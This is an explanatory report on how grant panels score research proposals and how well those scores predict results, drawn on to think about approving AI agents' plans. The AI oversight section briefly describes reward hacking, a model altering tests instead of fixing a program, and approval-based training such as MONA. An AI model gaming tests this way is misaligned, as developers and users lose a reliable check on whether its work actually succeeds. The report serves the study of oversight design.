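# Judging Plans Before or After They Are Carried Out: Evidence from Research Grants and What It Implies for Approving AI Plans

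## Judging work before it is done and after

Public agencies that fund science mostly choose projects by asking other scientists to score proposals. Researchers have long worried that these panels are too cautious. *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science* (Franzoni and Stephan, 2021) describes the complaint that reviewers focus on feasibility and on what could go wrong, and so pass over work that might lead to a breakthrough. Some oversight of AI systems now works in a similar way. An overseer, which can be a person, a panel or another AI system, reviews an AI system's plan and approves or refuses it before the system carries it out. If expert panels choose cautiously among research proposals, will overseers who approve AI plans do the same?

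Ex ante review means judging a proposal or plan before anyone carries it out. Ex post review means judging work after it is done, when the results are known. Gross and Bergstrom (2021) point out in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* that most research has to pass both, since a scientist needs a grant to do the work and a journal to publish it. Grant reviewers can only make an educated guess at how much the work will change what scientists believe, while journal reviewers can judge this from the results. Tartari and Kolympiris, in *Peer review for science funding*, caution against applying lessons from journal review to grant review, because only grant review involves a forecast.

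A great deal of money depends on such forecasts. Tartari and Kolympiris report that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency for biomedical research, distributed more than 80% of its $39 billion budget through peer review in 2021. Much of the research on grant review concerns the NIH, so this report describes its procedure in some detail.

### One application, from proposal to paper

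NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) describes how the agency reviews an application for an R01, its standard grant for a project that a scientist has devised. The application goes to a study section, a panel of scientists who work in or near the field. At least three of them read it closely and write critiques, and each gives it a preliminary score for "overall impact" from 1 (best) to 9. Overall impact is the reviewer's estimate of how likely the project is to have a strong and lasting influence on its field, so the central number in the procedure is a forecast.

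The assigned reviewers judge some components separately. A reviewer guide from NIH (2025) summarizes these as three questions: should the work be done, can it be done well, and are the expertise and resources in place? Under NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework*, which applies to most project grants submitted since January 2025, reviewers give one score for the importance of the research and another for its rigor and feasibility. They mark expertise and resources only as sufficient or not, a change meant to reduce the influence of reputation. Reviewers decide how to weigh the components in the overall score rather than averaging them, so two people can agree on every component and still give different overall scores.

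These criteria contain no instruction to avoid risk. Where feasibility is doubtful, reviewers are to consider whether the chance of a major advance makes up for the doubt. Under the framework, a project with no novel concepts or methods may still be of critical importance to its field. If panels do lean towards caution, the cause is something other than the written rules.

Suppose an application's three preliminary scores are 2, 3 and 3, and that these put it in the better half of the pile. The panel usually discusses roughly that half, and the other applicants receive their critiques but no final score. The assigned reviewers may change their minds during the discussion. Afterwards every panel member votes privately, including the majority who were not assigned the application. If nine of twenty members give it a 2, ten give it a 3 and one gives it a 4, the average is 2.6. According to *Scoring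 & Summary Statements*, a guide for applicants from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), NIH rounds the average to one decimal place and multiplies it by ten, so the application's final score is 26.

Some panels score more generously than others, so for most R01s the agency also computes a percentile. *Scoring and Summary Statements*, a page from the neurological institute NINDS, defines the percentile as an application's rank against the others that the same study section reviewed at its last three meetings. Lower percentiles are better, so an application at the 12th percentile is about an eighth of the way down the list.

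NIH consists of institutes and centers with their own budgets, and until the end of 2025 about half of them used a payline, the score or percentile an application had to reach to be funded. When NIAID's payline was the 12th percentile, it automatically funded every R01 application ranked 12 or better that had no administrative problems. Paylines moved with the budget. NIAID's payline for established investigators was the 8th percentile at the end of fiscal year 2013 and the 13th at the end of fiscal year 2018, so an application at the 12th percentile would have missed the payline in 2013 and met it in 2018. Institutes also made exceptions in both directions, and some gave paylines less weight. *Success Rate, Percentile Ranks and Grant Budgets*, from the institute for general medical sciences (NIGMS), explains that NIGMS also considered the breadth of its portfolio and how much money an applicant's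 laboratory already had.

NIH (2025) announced that from the January 2026 round its institutes would stop relying on paylines and would weigh scores together with priorities, budgets and the written critiques. Under NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026), most panels discuss only 30 to 35% of applications, at least through the January 2027 round, though the middle third stays eligible for funding without discussion. In August 2026 the agency proposed withholding final scores and percentiles from everyone outside the panel stage, including its own program staff, and telling them only whether an application was "most competitive", "competitive" or "not discussed". In early November, *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes* (DrugMonkey, 2026), a biomedical researcher's blog post, still treated this as a proposal.

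The White House's *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*, an executive order of August 2025, also requires agencies to have senior political appointees review discretionary grants. A rule proposed in 2026 states that peer review "remains advisory", according to Scientific American's *White House proposes new rules giving political appointees final approval*. Meanwhile, the success rate for NIH research project grants fell from 21.3% to 13.0% over two years, according to NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026).

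These changes matter less for the evidence than for applicants. Comparing a panel's judgment with what the research later achieved requires applications that panels scored years ago, under the older procedure. Most of that evidence therefore uses scores, percentiles and paylines.

If the application succeeds, the laboratory spends several years on the experiments and sends a manuscript to a journal, where an editor passes it to a few outside specialists, the referees. They could be the same people who sat on the study section, but their task is different because they now have the data. They can check whether the controls worked and whether the effect is large, and they know whether the answer surprised them. The editor reads their reports and accepts the paper, asks for revisions or rejects it. The referees do not see the work that failed, much of which, as Franzoni and Stephan note, is never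 published.

In practice the two kinds of review overlap. Applicants include preliminary data in their proposals, and when a scientist applies to renew a grant, NIH reviewers assess the progress made in the last funding period, so they are partly judging finished work. A journal referee knows the results but still has to guess what other scientists will make of them.

### Novelty, risk, ambition and legibility

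"Cautious" can mean several things, and researchers do not always distinguish between them. For example, a writer may cite a study of how reviewers treat unfamiliar ideas as proof that reviewers dislike risk. Four properties of a project therefore need separate names.

Novelty is how far a project departs from existing work. A team that applies a well-tested imaging method from astronomy to living cells is doing something novel, but it may be almost sure of getting usable pictures.

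Risk is how widely a project's possible outcomes are spread, including the chance that it fails. Franzoni and Stephan place the Cochrane review, which pools the results of many studies of one medical treatment, at the bottom of the scale. Such a review takes rigor and helps doctors, and anyone who starts one can be confident of finishing and publishing it. Their best example of why risk should be kept separate from novelty is the immunologist James Allison. He had spent much of his career on CTLA-4, a molecule on the surface of immune cells that dampens their response, and wanted to block it so that the immune system would attack tumors. By the mid-2000s, cancer vaccines had performed poorly, several other antibodies had caused serious harm, and drug companies had lost interest in the whole approach. Allison continued his work with a small biotechnology firm. The resulting drug won US approval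 in 2011, and he shared a Nobel Prize in 2018. The risk was in continuing an old line of work, so a reviewer who equated risk with a change of direction would have missed it.

The word "risk" also has two meanings, and the difference becomes important once AI is involved. On ethics boards' forms, a risk is a possible harm, while a funder that advertises for "risky research" means research with a wide range of possible outcomes, some of them very good. Franzoni and Stephan use the funder's meaning. They observe that outcomes in science are seldom much worse than no change, because most failed projects use up time and money but otherwise leave things as they were. They exclude cases in which nobody can put odds on the outcomes, or even list them, and call these ambiguity or radical uncertainty.

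Ambition is the size of what a project sets out to achieve. The Human Genome Project, launched in 1990 to read all three billion base pairs of human DNA, was among the most ambitious projects in biology. According to Franzoni and Stephan, it carried little risk of outright failure, since the techniques available at the start were enough to guarantee eventual success. It was unclear whether fifteen years would be enough, but a working draft was finished within ten.

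A plan is legible when the person judging it can follow its reasons and likely effects, so legibility depends on the judge as well as the plan. Two applications might propose identical experiments, one in clear prose and the other full of typos and internal contradictions. They are equally novel and risky, yet NIAID warns applicants that clarity of presentation can "make or break" an application. Even when an application is well written, a statistical argument that is obvious to one panel member may be opaque to a surgeon on the same panel. An overseer who rejects an AI system's plan because its reasoning is impossible to follow may therefore be rejecting quite an ordinary plan.

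### Where approval in advance enters AI oversight

An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a code editor or a web browser. In the most familiar case of judging its work in advance, the agent may show its user a plan and, as with a grant, start only after the plan is approved. For example, a programmer who has asked for a faster database might see a plan to rewrite three files and delete a table, and approve only the rewriting.

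Approval can also serve as a training signal. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a numerical reward for what it does and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward. Developers often base the reward on the outcome, such as whether a program passed its tests. This can lead to reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the training measure by doing something its designers did not want. For example, it may learn to alter the tests instead of fixing the program. One response, used in the training method MONA, is to base the reward for a step on how well an overseer expects it to turn out rather than on how it did turn out. The term "approval-based oversight" covers both this use of approval in training and simple permission to act.

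Refusing a plan during training also changes what the model will propose next time. Gross and Bergstrom make a similar point about scientists. Peer review screens out weak projects, but it also influences which questions researchers take up, because they know their projects will have to pass review.

The last case is very close to grant review itself. AI systems can now propose more research projects of their own than anyone has the computing power or laboratory time to run, so a person has to choose which ones go ahead.

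In all three cases, as in grant review, the proposer knows more than the judge, and neither has seen the results yet. An applicant who has worked on a problem for years may have good hunches that are hard to defend on paper. According to Gross and Bergstrom, scientists can use such private beliefs when others will judge the finished result, but not when they must first persuade reviewers who do not share them. An AI agent that has read an entire code base may be in much the same position with a user who has read a tenth of it. Grants are a sensible place to look for evidence because funders have reviewed proposals for decades and kept records, while the approval of AI plans has a far shorter history.

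The comparison between grants and AI plans may still fail. A study section ranks applications against one another because there isn't enough money to fund them all, whereas a user can approve every plan an agent offers, or approve one step and check the result before deciding on the next. Scientists on a panel often disagree about the same proposal, while an AI overseer might be more consistent or might make the same mistake every time. A failed research project also usually does no harm, but an agent with access to a company's database can do a good deal. A user who refuses a plan for that reason may be using the approval step as intended.

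## How far reviewers agree about the same proposal

A score that depends mainly on who reads the proposal is weak evidence about the proposal. Researchers who study grant review therefore often start with inter-rater reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals rather than between reviewers.

Most studies measure it with the intraclass correlation, or ICC. Scores vary for two reasons: some proposals have better averages than others, and the reviewers of any one proposal scatter around its average. Statisticians express each kind of spread as a variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The ICC is then

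ICC = variance between proposals ÷ (variance between proposals + variance among reviewers of the same proposal)

Suppose that on NIH's nine-point scale the variance between proposals is 0.4 and the variance among reviewers of the same proposal is 1.6. The total variance is then 2.0 and the ICC is 0.4 ÷ 2.0, or 0.2, so a fifth of the variation in scores comes from differences between proposals. The ICC is also the expected correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same proposal.

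Averaging helps because independent errors partly cancel. The average of three reviewers keeps all the variance between proposals but only a third of the variance among reviewers, so its reliability is 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.53), or about 0.43. The general rule is the Spearman-Brown formula, in which r is the reliability of one reviewer and n is the number of reviewers:

reliability of the average = n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

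If r is 0.2, it takes 16 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.8. The formula applies only if reviewers score independently, and they no longer do once the panel starts discussing the proposal.

### Reviewers working alone

The largest study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), covers 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012) uses eleven years of applications to the Austrian Science Fund, the country's main funder of basic research. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) analyzes one set of scores from NIH and another from the American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS), which organizes reviews for other funders. These studies include both weak and strong applications.

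Two other studies used only projects that NIH eventually funded, because its public database doesn't list applications that were never funded. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals*, used data from an experiment in which 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 proposals, giving each proposal about 26 reviewers. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, had 43 reviewers score and critique 25 applications. Both samples included the original versions of some proposals that NIH rejected at first and funded after revision.

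| Study | Proposals | Reliability of one reviewer | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesselberg and colleagues | 24,690, Norway | 0.18 to 0.29 | 0.50 to 0.65 (3.5 to 4.7 reviewers) |
| Mutz and colleagues | 8,329, Austria | 0.26 | 0.50 (2.8 reviewers) |
| Erosheva and colleagues | 2,076, NIH | 0.34 | 0.61 (3 reviewers) |
| Erosheva and colleagues | 72, AIBS | 0.37 | 0.64 (3 reviewers) |
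| Forscher and colleagues | 48, NIH, all eventually funded | about 0.08 | 0.2 (3 reviewers) |
| Pier and colleagues | 25, NIH, all eventually funded | 0 | 0 |

The figure of 0.08 comes from applying the Spearman-Brown formula to the results of Forscher and colleagues, who reported only that three reviewers together reach 0.2 and that 12 would be needed for 0.5. Their reviewers agreed most about the investigator, perhaps because anyone can count publications and past grants, though these counts may not identify good projects. The reviewers agreed much less about the significance of the research, which would need 17 to 21 reviewers to reach 0.5.

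Pier and colleagues found no agreement in the written critiques either. Reviewers also differed in how they turned a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score, so two people could list similar faults and still give different scores.

Researchers disagree about whether even the higher figures show good reliability. Erosheva and colleagues call 0.61 "good", following a rule of thumb from psychological testing. Hesselberg and colleagues set the bar at 0.75, and their funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach it. Low reliability limits how well scores can predict later results and, as *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) points out, how closely a language model's scores can match those of human reviewers.

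### Strong proposals and the full range

The studies with the lowest figures also left out most of the weak proposals, and Erosheva and colleagues argue that this exclusion lowered the figures. The numerator of the ICC is the variance between proposals. If a researcher keeps only good proposals, that variance shrinks while reviewers disagree about as much as before, so the ICC falls towards zero. When Erosheva and colleagues dropped roughly the weakest 30% of applications from their own data, the estimated reliability of a single reviewer fell to zero. With only two or three reviewers per proposal, the usual statistical methods can also give an estimate of exactly zero when the true value is somewhat higher.

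A low ICC can mean that reviewers disagree a lot or that the proposals are much alike. The Foundation Dam, one of the Norwegian funders, had the lowest ICC of the four even though its reviewers differed least from one another, with scores on average 0.54 points from the proposal's mean on a seven-point scale. Its ICC was low because the scores were bunched together and there was little difference between proposals to detect.

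This probably explains much of the gap between 0.34 and 0.08, though perhaps not all of it. Erosheva and colleagues chose the best proposals using the same scores whose reliability they then measured, which lowers the estimate more than choosing them by an earlier, separate review would. The 48 proposals that Forscher and colleagues studied were also more varied than "all eventually funded" suggests. When NIH first reviewed them, some scored as badly as 5.7, and panels did not discuss four of them.

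Which reliability figure matters depends on the decision. A funder separating sound proposals from hopeless ones needs reliability over the full range, and three reviewers provide a fair amount of it. But a funder with a payline at the 12th percentile is choosing among strong proposals, and the lower figures are more relevant there. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding in 81 to 82% of cases for the poorer applications, but only 33 to 35% for the top ones. Part of the difference arises because the study counted all scores from 2.0 to 5.0 as unfundable, so two reviewers could give very different scores and still agree.

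In *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, Schmaling and Gallo (2024) cite the full-range figures of 0.61 and 0.64 as an improvement on earlier estimates, but their own results are mixed. They asked 605 experienced reviewers to score short summaries of invented proposals. When a summary had no weaknesses, 55% of reviewers gave the same overall score. When it described problems with both the investigator and the methods, only 29% gave the most common score. Reviewers seem to agree more easily that a proposal has faults than on how much those faults matter.

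### Would another panel have funded it?

An ICC is less useful to an applicant than the chance that different reviewers would have changed the decision. Cole, Cole and Simon tried to estimate that chance in a 1981 study, which Harnad (1985) describes and criticizes in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*. They took 150 proposals to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), 50 each from chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. NSF had funded half of them. They sent the proposals to new reviewers, ranked the proposals by the new scores, and counted a "reversal" whenever one moved between the top and bottom halves.

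The decision was reversed for about a quarter of the proposals. Coin tosses would have reversed half, so the three researchers concluded that a proposal's fate depended about half on its merits and its investigator and about half on "the luck of the reviewer draw".

Harnad correctly objects that the reversals add nothing to the simpler finding that the old and new average scores had a correlation between 0.60 and 0.66. Each average came from slightly fewer than four reviewers, and the Spearman-Brown formula gives about that correlation if a single reviewer's reliability is around 0.3, close to the Austrian and full-range NIH figures. The same data can be presented as a lottery or as moderate agreement. Harnad also notes that NSF's program directors read the comments as well as the scores and did not fund exactly half of the proposals they received, so the reversals were not real funding decisions.

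Evidence from Australia is closer to real decisions. *Funding grant proposals for scientific research* (Graves, Barnett and Clarke, 2011) measured the randomness in awards by the National Health and Medical Research Council. The council's 45 panels had 7 to 13 members each, and every member scored each proposal. According to Lab Online's *Winning research funding roulette can come down to chance*, the study examined 2,705 proposals from 2009 and found that chance played a part in many of the decisions. Graves said that in many cases an applicant needs luck as well as a really good proposal.

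In a separate experiment, two independent panels considered the same 60 applications to the council. They agreed on 83% of the applications, but most of that agreement was on rejections. They agreed to fund 23% and to reject 60%. If the two panels funded similar numbers, each would have rejected roughly one in four of the applications that the other funded.

### Agreement after discussion

Most of these figures describe people scoring alone, and defenders of panels can reply that discussion corrects their mistakes. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *'Your comments are meaner than your score'*, tested this by running and recording four simulated NIH panels with 42 experienced reviewers and a common pool of 25 cancer research applications. Most participants who answered a survey afterwards rated the meetings as very similar or identical to real ones.

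They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as much as they would by chance, and negative when they agree less than that. Among individual reviewers before the meetings, alpha was 0.08. After discussion, it rose to 0.67 within panels but fell from 0.23 to -0.05 between panels.

An application called "Abel" in the study shows how much panels could differ. One panel gave it a final score of 20, the best of any application it discussed, while another gave it 50, the worst of any it discussed. A third gave it 29, and the fourth ranked it too low to discuss. NIH's percentiles correct for panels that are harsh overall, but can't correct for panels that put the same application at opposite ends of their rankings.

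The recordings suggest how this happens. In one panel, the three assigned reviewers of an application called "Molloy" had each announced a 4 when the chair said that the concerns were serious and that "four is a very high score". One reviewer changed to a 5, and the other two immediately did the same. NIH expects the remaining members to vote within the range that the assigned reviewers announce, or to say openly that they are going outside it, so once all three had announced a 5, the others had little room to choose a different score. The final score was 50. The assigned reviewers in both this panel and a second one had started from an average of 3.0, but the second panel gave the application a 30.

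The chair may have been right about Molloy, but the panel's unanimity is no evidence either way. Agreement among twelve people who score independently suggests that something about the proposal led them to the same view. If eleven of them have just heard the twelfth's opinion, they may agree because they share a mistake, and the Spearman-Brown formula no longer applies to their average. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, report that panels that talked more about what scores should mean also converged more, though there were only four panels and each may have settled on its own meaning for a score of 4.

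The evidence that discussion increases disagreement between panels is weaker than the evidence that it fails to reduce disagreement. Only 12 applications were discussed by more than one panel, and the increase in disagreement narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In a Finnish study that Pier and colleagues cite, two panels reviewed the same 65 applications, and discussion did not improve reliability there either.

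### What disagreement can mean

Some disagreement is noise. A reviewer who would give a proposal a 3 in the morning may give it a 4 when tired in the afternoon. Schmaling and Gallo had 83 of their reviewers score the same summaries again two weeks later. For the flawless summary, the two sets of overall scores had an ICC of 0.61, so reviewers did not fully reproduce their own scores. Averaging scores is the right way to handle this kind of noise.

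Hesselberg and colleagues found that most disagreement came from how individual reviewers judged particular applications. Removing every reviewer's general harshness or leniency would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5%.

Reviewers may also know different things. Suppose two biologists give a proposal a good score of 2, and a statistician gives it an 8 because the planned experiment can't answer the question. The average is 4, a score none of them gave. The proposal should fail if the statistician is right, but it deserves a 2 if the statistician has misread the design. A funder can only tell which is true by reading the reviewers' reasons. In the Norwegian data, reviewers chosen for their expertise in the subject disagreed roughly 15% more than general panel members. They may have noticed more to disagree about, or funders may have sent them the harder cases.

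Finally, reviewers may agree on all the facts and want different things from research. One may prefer a modest result that is almost certain, while another would accept a likely failure for a small chance of a breakthrough. Harnad regards some disagreement as healthy and even essential to science. The blog post *peer review agreement* argues that if differences are legitimate, reviewers should talk them through, because scoring them early and averaging the scores discards information. The simulated panels show a risk in that advice, since talking can also make people conform. Collecting independent scores and reasons before reviewers talk would at least preserve a record of the original disagreement.

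Adding reviewers gives a steadier estimate of what the average reviewer prefers, but it does not settle a difference in values. If most reviewers in the pool prefer safe projects, a panel of sixteen will favor safe projects more consistently than a panel of three.

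## How well review scores predict what the research achieves

Reviewers could agree perfectly and still be wrong about which projects will succeed. Predictive validity is how well their scores forecast what the research later achieves. Hesselberg and colleagues quote a literature review that calls grant review "at best, a weak predictor" of research performance, partly because reviewers disagree so much. Yet the largest study of NIH grants found that better scores were consistently associated with better results.

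### Two readings of the same grants

The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha published that study in 2015, using 137,215 R01 grants that NIH had funded between 1980 and 2008. For each grant, they counted the papers that acknowledged it within five years of approval, the citations those papers had received by 2013, and the patents that cited the grant or its papers. They left out rejected applications because a grant pays for staff and equipment, so funded projects would probably outperform unfunded ones even if the panel had chosen at random.

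A good score might simply reflect the applicant's fame, so Li and Agha compared grants that the same study section had reviewed in the same year, and adjusted for each applicant's earlier papers and citations, experience, past grants and institution. After these adjustments, a score one standard deviation worse (about ten percentile points) was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer papers and 14% fewer patents. Before they adjusted for the applicant's record, the gap in citations was almost 20%, so about a quarter of the panels' apparent skill at predicting citations came from information available in a CV.

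The scores were best at predicting the biggest successes. A score one standard deviation worse went with 22% fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1% of their year, compared with 16% fewer in the top 5%. The relationship was also steepest among the best-scored grants. A grant near percentile 0 was expected to produce 0.05 more of these top 0.1% papers than a grant near the 10th percentile. Such papers are so rare that 0.05 more would double the average number per grant. Between the 20th and 30th percentiles, the expected difference was only 0.0004. Grants with better scores did not produce fewer papers that hardly anyone cited.

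Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the same data and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They objected that the sample included grants with scores beyond the 40th percentile, which would have had no chance of funding by the time they wrote. They kept only the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better, because NIH funding cutoffs seldom went past that point. Among these, percentile scores accounted for about 1% of the variation in citations.

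They also calculated the area under the curve, or AUC, a common measure of how well a score separates two groups. Here, it is the probability that a grant drawn at random from the more-cited half had a better percentile score than one drawn at random from the less-cited half, with ties counting as half. Scores that separated the two groups perfectly would give an AUC of 1, and coin tosses would give 0.5. Fang and colleagues got 0.54. The average percentile, where zero is best, was 9.2 in the more-cited half and 9.9 in the less-cited half. Of the 1,987 grants at percentile zero, 17% produced no citations.

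Both results can be true because Li and Agha described averages, while the AUC describes individual grants. In the data that Fang and colleagues used, each one-point improvement in percentile was associated with about 9.6 more citations, so grants at the 5th percentile received on average 96 more citations than grants at the 15th. But when Fang and colleagues used percentiles to predict citations for individual grants, the typical error was about 600 citations. An agency that funds thousands of projects would still benefit from choosing the 5th percentile over the 15th, since most of the individual errors average out, but a program officer choosing between two applications learns very little from a ten-point difference about which will do better.

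The 1% figure somewhat understates the reviewers' accuracy. Fang and colleagues pooled grants from many fields and almost three decades, so some of the variation in citations comes from differences in citation habits between fields and years. A study section ranks applications within one field at one time and has no reason to predict those differences. But they can't be the main reason the scores predict citations so poorly, because a study that removed them found an even lower AUC.

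That study, *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment* (Lauer and colleagues, 2015), followed 6,873 grants from NIH's heart, lung and blood institute. A paper counted as a success if it was among the 10% most cited for its topic, type and year. Better-ranked grants produced somewhat more of these papers, but the AUC was only 0.52. Better-ranked grants also had larger budgets, and the number of top papers per million dollars was unrelated to percentile. *Prior publication productivity, grant percentile ranking, and topic-normalized citation impact* (Kaltman, Evans and colleagues, 2014) found that applicants' earlier publication records predicted the citation impact of the institute's grants, while percentiles did not. Earlier work by Danthi and others on 1,492 of the institute's grants also found no relationship between percentile and citations.

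Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, suggest that panels can recognize the top 2% of applications and those that will underperform, but predict little between the 2nd and 20th percentiles. They also mention that the panels' apparent success with the top 2% could instead reflect the Matthew effect, in which well-known scientists attract more grants and recognition than their work alone would earn. Li and Agha's adjustments for past record should remove much of this effect, but a scientist's reputation also depends on things that don't appear on a CV.

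The American Institute of Biological Sciences examined a biomedical program that it had reviewed for another funder. *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures* (Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues, 2014) used scores for 2,063 applications and citation records for the 227 that the funder chose. When the funded grants were grouped by score, scores explained 44% of the variation in the groups' average citations. Averaging within groups hides most of the scatter between individual grants, so this figure does not show how well scores predict a single grant's citations. The paper also compared the better-scored grants with the rest. The difference in citations was statistically significant but corresponds to a correlation of about 0.18, which means that scores explain roughly 3% of the variation in citations between individual grants.

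### What the payline hides

All these figures come from funded grants. Seeing outcomes only for the selected proposals weakens a correlation, much as leaving out weak proposals lowers the ICC. Statisticians call this range restriction, and the standard correction is

r′ = u × r ÷ √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

Here r is the correlation between score and outcome among all applications, and r′ is the correlation among funded applications. u is the standard deviation of scores among funded applications divided by the standard deviation of scores among all applications.

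Suppose scores follow a bell curve and a funder accepts the top 20%. The accepted scores are then bunched together, and u is about 0.47. If the correlation among all applicants is 0.40, the top of the fraction is 0.47 × 0.40, or 0.188, and the bottom is √(1 − 0.16 + 0.035), or about 0.935. The correlation among funded applicants is therefore about 0.20. The share of variation that scores explain falls from 16% to 4%, even though the reviewers are just as good as before.

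*Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) describes a real screening test for pilots. Its scores had a correlation of 0.64 with success in pilot training, but only 0.18 among the 13% of applicants who scored highest. The formula would have given about 0.34 for that group, so it is only a rough guide.

Fang and colleagues' result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09 among grants in the top 20%. Applying the formula in reverse gives a correlation of about 0.19 among all applicants. This estimate assumes that scores and citations are related in the same way below the payline as above it, and there is hardly any data to check that. If the estimate is roughly right, range restriction explains a good part of the weak result, but NIH panels' scores would still predict citations only modestly among all applicants.

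Lindner and Nakamura think studies of funded grants cannot properly test NIH review. Both worked at the NIH center that runs most of the agency's review panels, so they had an interest in the answer, but they support their objections with data on 39,337 applications from 2007 and 2008. NIH funded 17.4% of these, and 97% of the funded applications scored at the 30th percentile or better.

The few applications that NIH funded despite poor scores were also not a random sample. Between the 30th and 35th percentiles, NIH funded about one application in 16, and staff picked the ones they thought stood out. About 15% of all awards went to applications that NIH would not have funded if it had followed the scores strictly. If staff choose well, poorly scored grants will do better than typical applications with the same scores would have, and the scores will look less predictive than they are. Li and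 Agha found signs of this among the roughly 1% of grants with percentiles worse than 50, which earned more citations than expected from their scores.

Staff do not always choose better than the panel, however. In a 2020 study of NIH's training awards for postdoctoral researchers, Ginther and Heggeness found that review scores predicted later research success better than staff discretion did. Staff may choose well when they rescue a few unusual applications, and less well when they override reviewers more often.

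Lindner and Nakamura also point out that the project NIH funds often differs from the one the panel scored. Institutes cut budgets and shorten projects, with larger cuts for applications that scored worse, and they negotiate with applicants over problems that reviewers found. If a reviewer spots a flawed experiment and the applicant then drops it, the project may succeed because the criticism was right, yet its poor score will count as a bad forecast. By contrast, projects that scored worse and received less money will probably produce fewer papers, which makes the panel look more perceptive than it was.

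A proper test, in their view, would require funding projects at random from the whole range of applications, including some that reviewers considered hopeless. That makes the test hard to justify to taxpayers.

### Grants and applicants below the line

Rejected applications are hard to study because agencies rarely release them. Buck and Marcum (2025) argue that applicants for public money should accept disclosure of at least their abstracts and scores, so that other researchers can check how well agencies choose.

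A partial test became possible in 2009, when the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, the US economic stimulus law, gave NIH $10.4 billion to spend quickly. NIH used some of it to fund applications that had already missed the payline. According to its heart institute, NHLBI, stimulus money extended the institute's funding range from the 15th percentile to the 25th, and to the 35th for early-stage investigators.

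Danthi, Wu and colleagues (2015), in *Citation impact of NHLBI R01 grants*, compared 165 of these stimulus grants with 458 grants the institute had funded in the usual way that year. The stimulus grants were smaller (a median of $1.03 million against $1.87 million) and shorter (3.0 years against 4.9). After adjustment for subject, article type and year, the median citation impact per million dollars was similar, at 2.15 for the stimulus grants and 2.03 for the others.

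This result is weaker evidence against the payline than it may seem. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) notes that failing to find a clear difference does not establish that the two groups were equivalent. Individual grants varied so widely that a comparison of 165 could easily miss a modest gap. Dividing by cost may also favor the smaller grants. Gallo and colleagues found that larger awards in their program did not produce more citations. If that is generally true, smaller grants will look efficient whatever their quality.

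A larger comparison across NIH, *Project Selection in NIH* (Park, Lee and Kim, 2014), had a different result. It compared 2,790 stimulus projects that had missed the payline with 9,866 regular projects. The stimulus projects received 13.8% fewer citations relative to cost, counting only each project's most-cited paper. They were also 2.2 percentage points less likely to produce a paper in the top 5% of the sample, though no more likely to publish nothing. The gap in citations almost disappeared once Park and colleagues adjusted for features such as team size and past funding, and they suggest that NIH may use such features as signs of quality. But they measured team size by counting authors on the resulting papers, so adjusting for it may have removed part of the success they were trying to explain.

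The regular projects' advantage is consistent with Li and Agha's finding that small differences in score matter on average. However, neither stimulus study provides much evidence about applications far below the payline, because NIH still did not fund them.

In *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024) also tried to correct statistically for the missing outcomes. They obtained 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals, both accepted and rejected, from the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder. They modeled which proposals the foundation would fund, then used the model to adjust the relationship between scores and later results. The adjustment depends on the assumption that a reviewer's workload affects funding decisions but is otherwise unrelated to a project's success.

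Even after this correction, scores were generally poor predictors of publications, citations and attention outside academia. Scores from reviewers whose papers were close to the proposal's topic did predict these outcomes. These experts were usually accurate when they gave a proposal a bad score but made large errors when they gave a good one. Reviewers with papers in *Science* or *Nature* had more influence on the funding decision, but their scores were not more predictive.

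Rejected ideas sometimes still lead to papers, with other funding or none. Franzoni and colleagues describe a 2017 study in which Li looked for published articles with titles similar to those of funded and unfunded NIH applications. Li found that panels with permanent members who knew an applicant's work were better at identifying strong proposals, but no better at identifying weak ones.

A study described in Physics World followed applicants rather than proposals, comparing junior scientists who had narrowly missed NIH funding with those who had narrowly won it. Over the next five years, 16% of the near-miss group's papers were highly cited, compared with 13% of the narrow winners' papers. This seems to suggest that panels had ranked the two groups in the wrong order or that failure had motivated the near-miss group to do better work.

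A much larger study makes both explanations less likely. Times Higher Education's *Help 'near miss' researchers reapply for funding, says study* (2025) reports on a Research on Research Institute analysis of more than 100,000 applications to 14 funding programs. The team also found higher citation rates among near-miss applicants who applied again. But scientists with highly cited work may be especially likely to reapply after a rejection, and counting only those who return makes the rejected group look stronger than it was. When the team followed everyone near the funding line, whether or not they reapplied, it found no clear difference in citation rates. Luxembourg's research fund, FNR, reports no sign of the early-setback effect among applicants to the country's programs.

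Among all applicants, by contrast, those who won funding had higher citation rates than those who did not. Their rates were already higher before they applied, so some of this difference may reflect what reviewers could see in their publication records.

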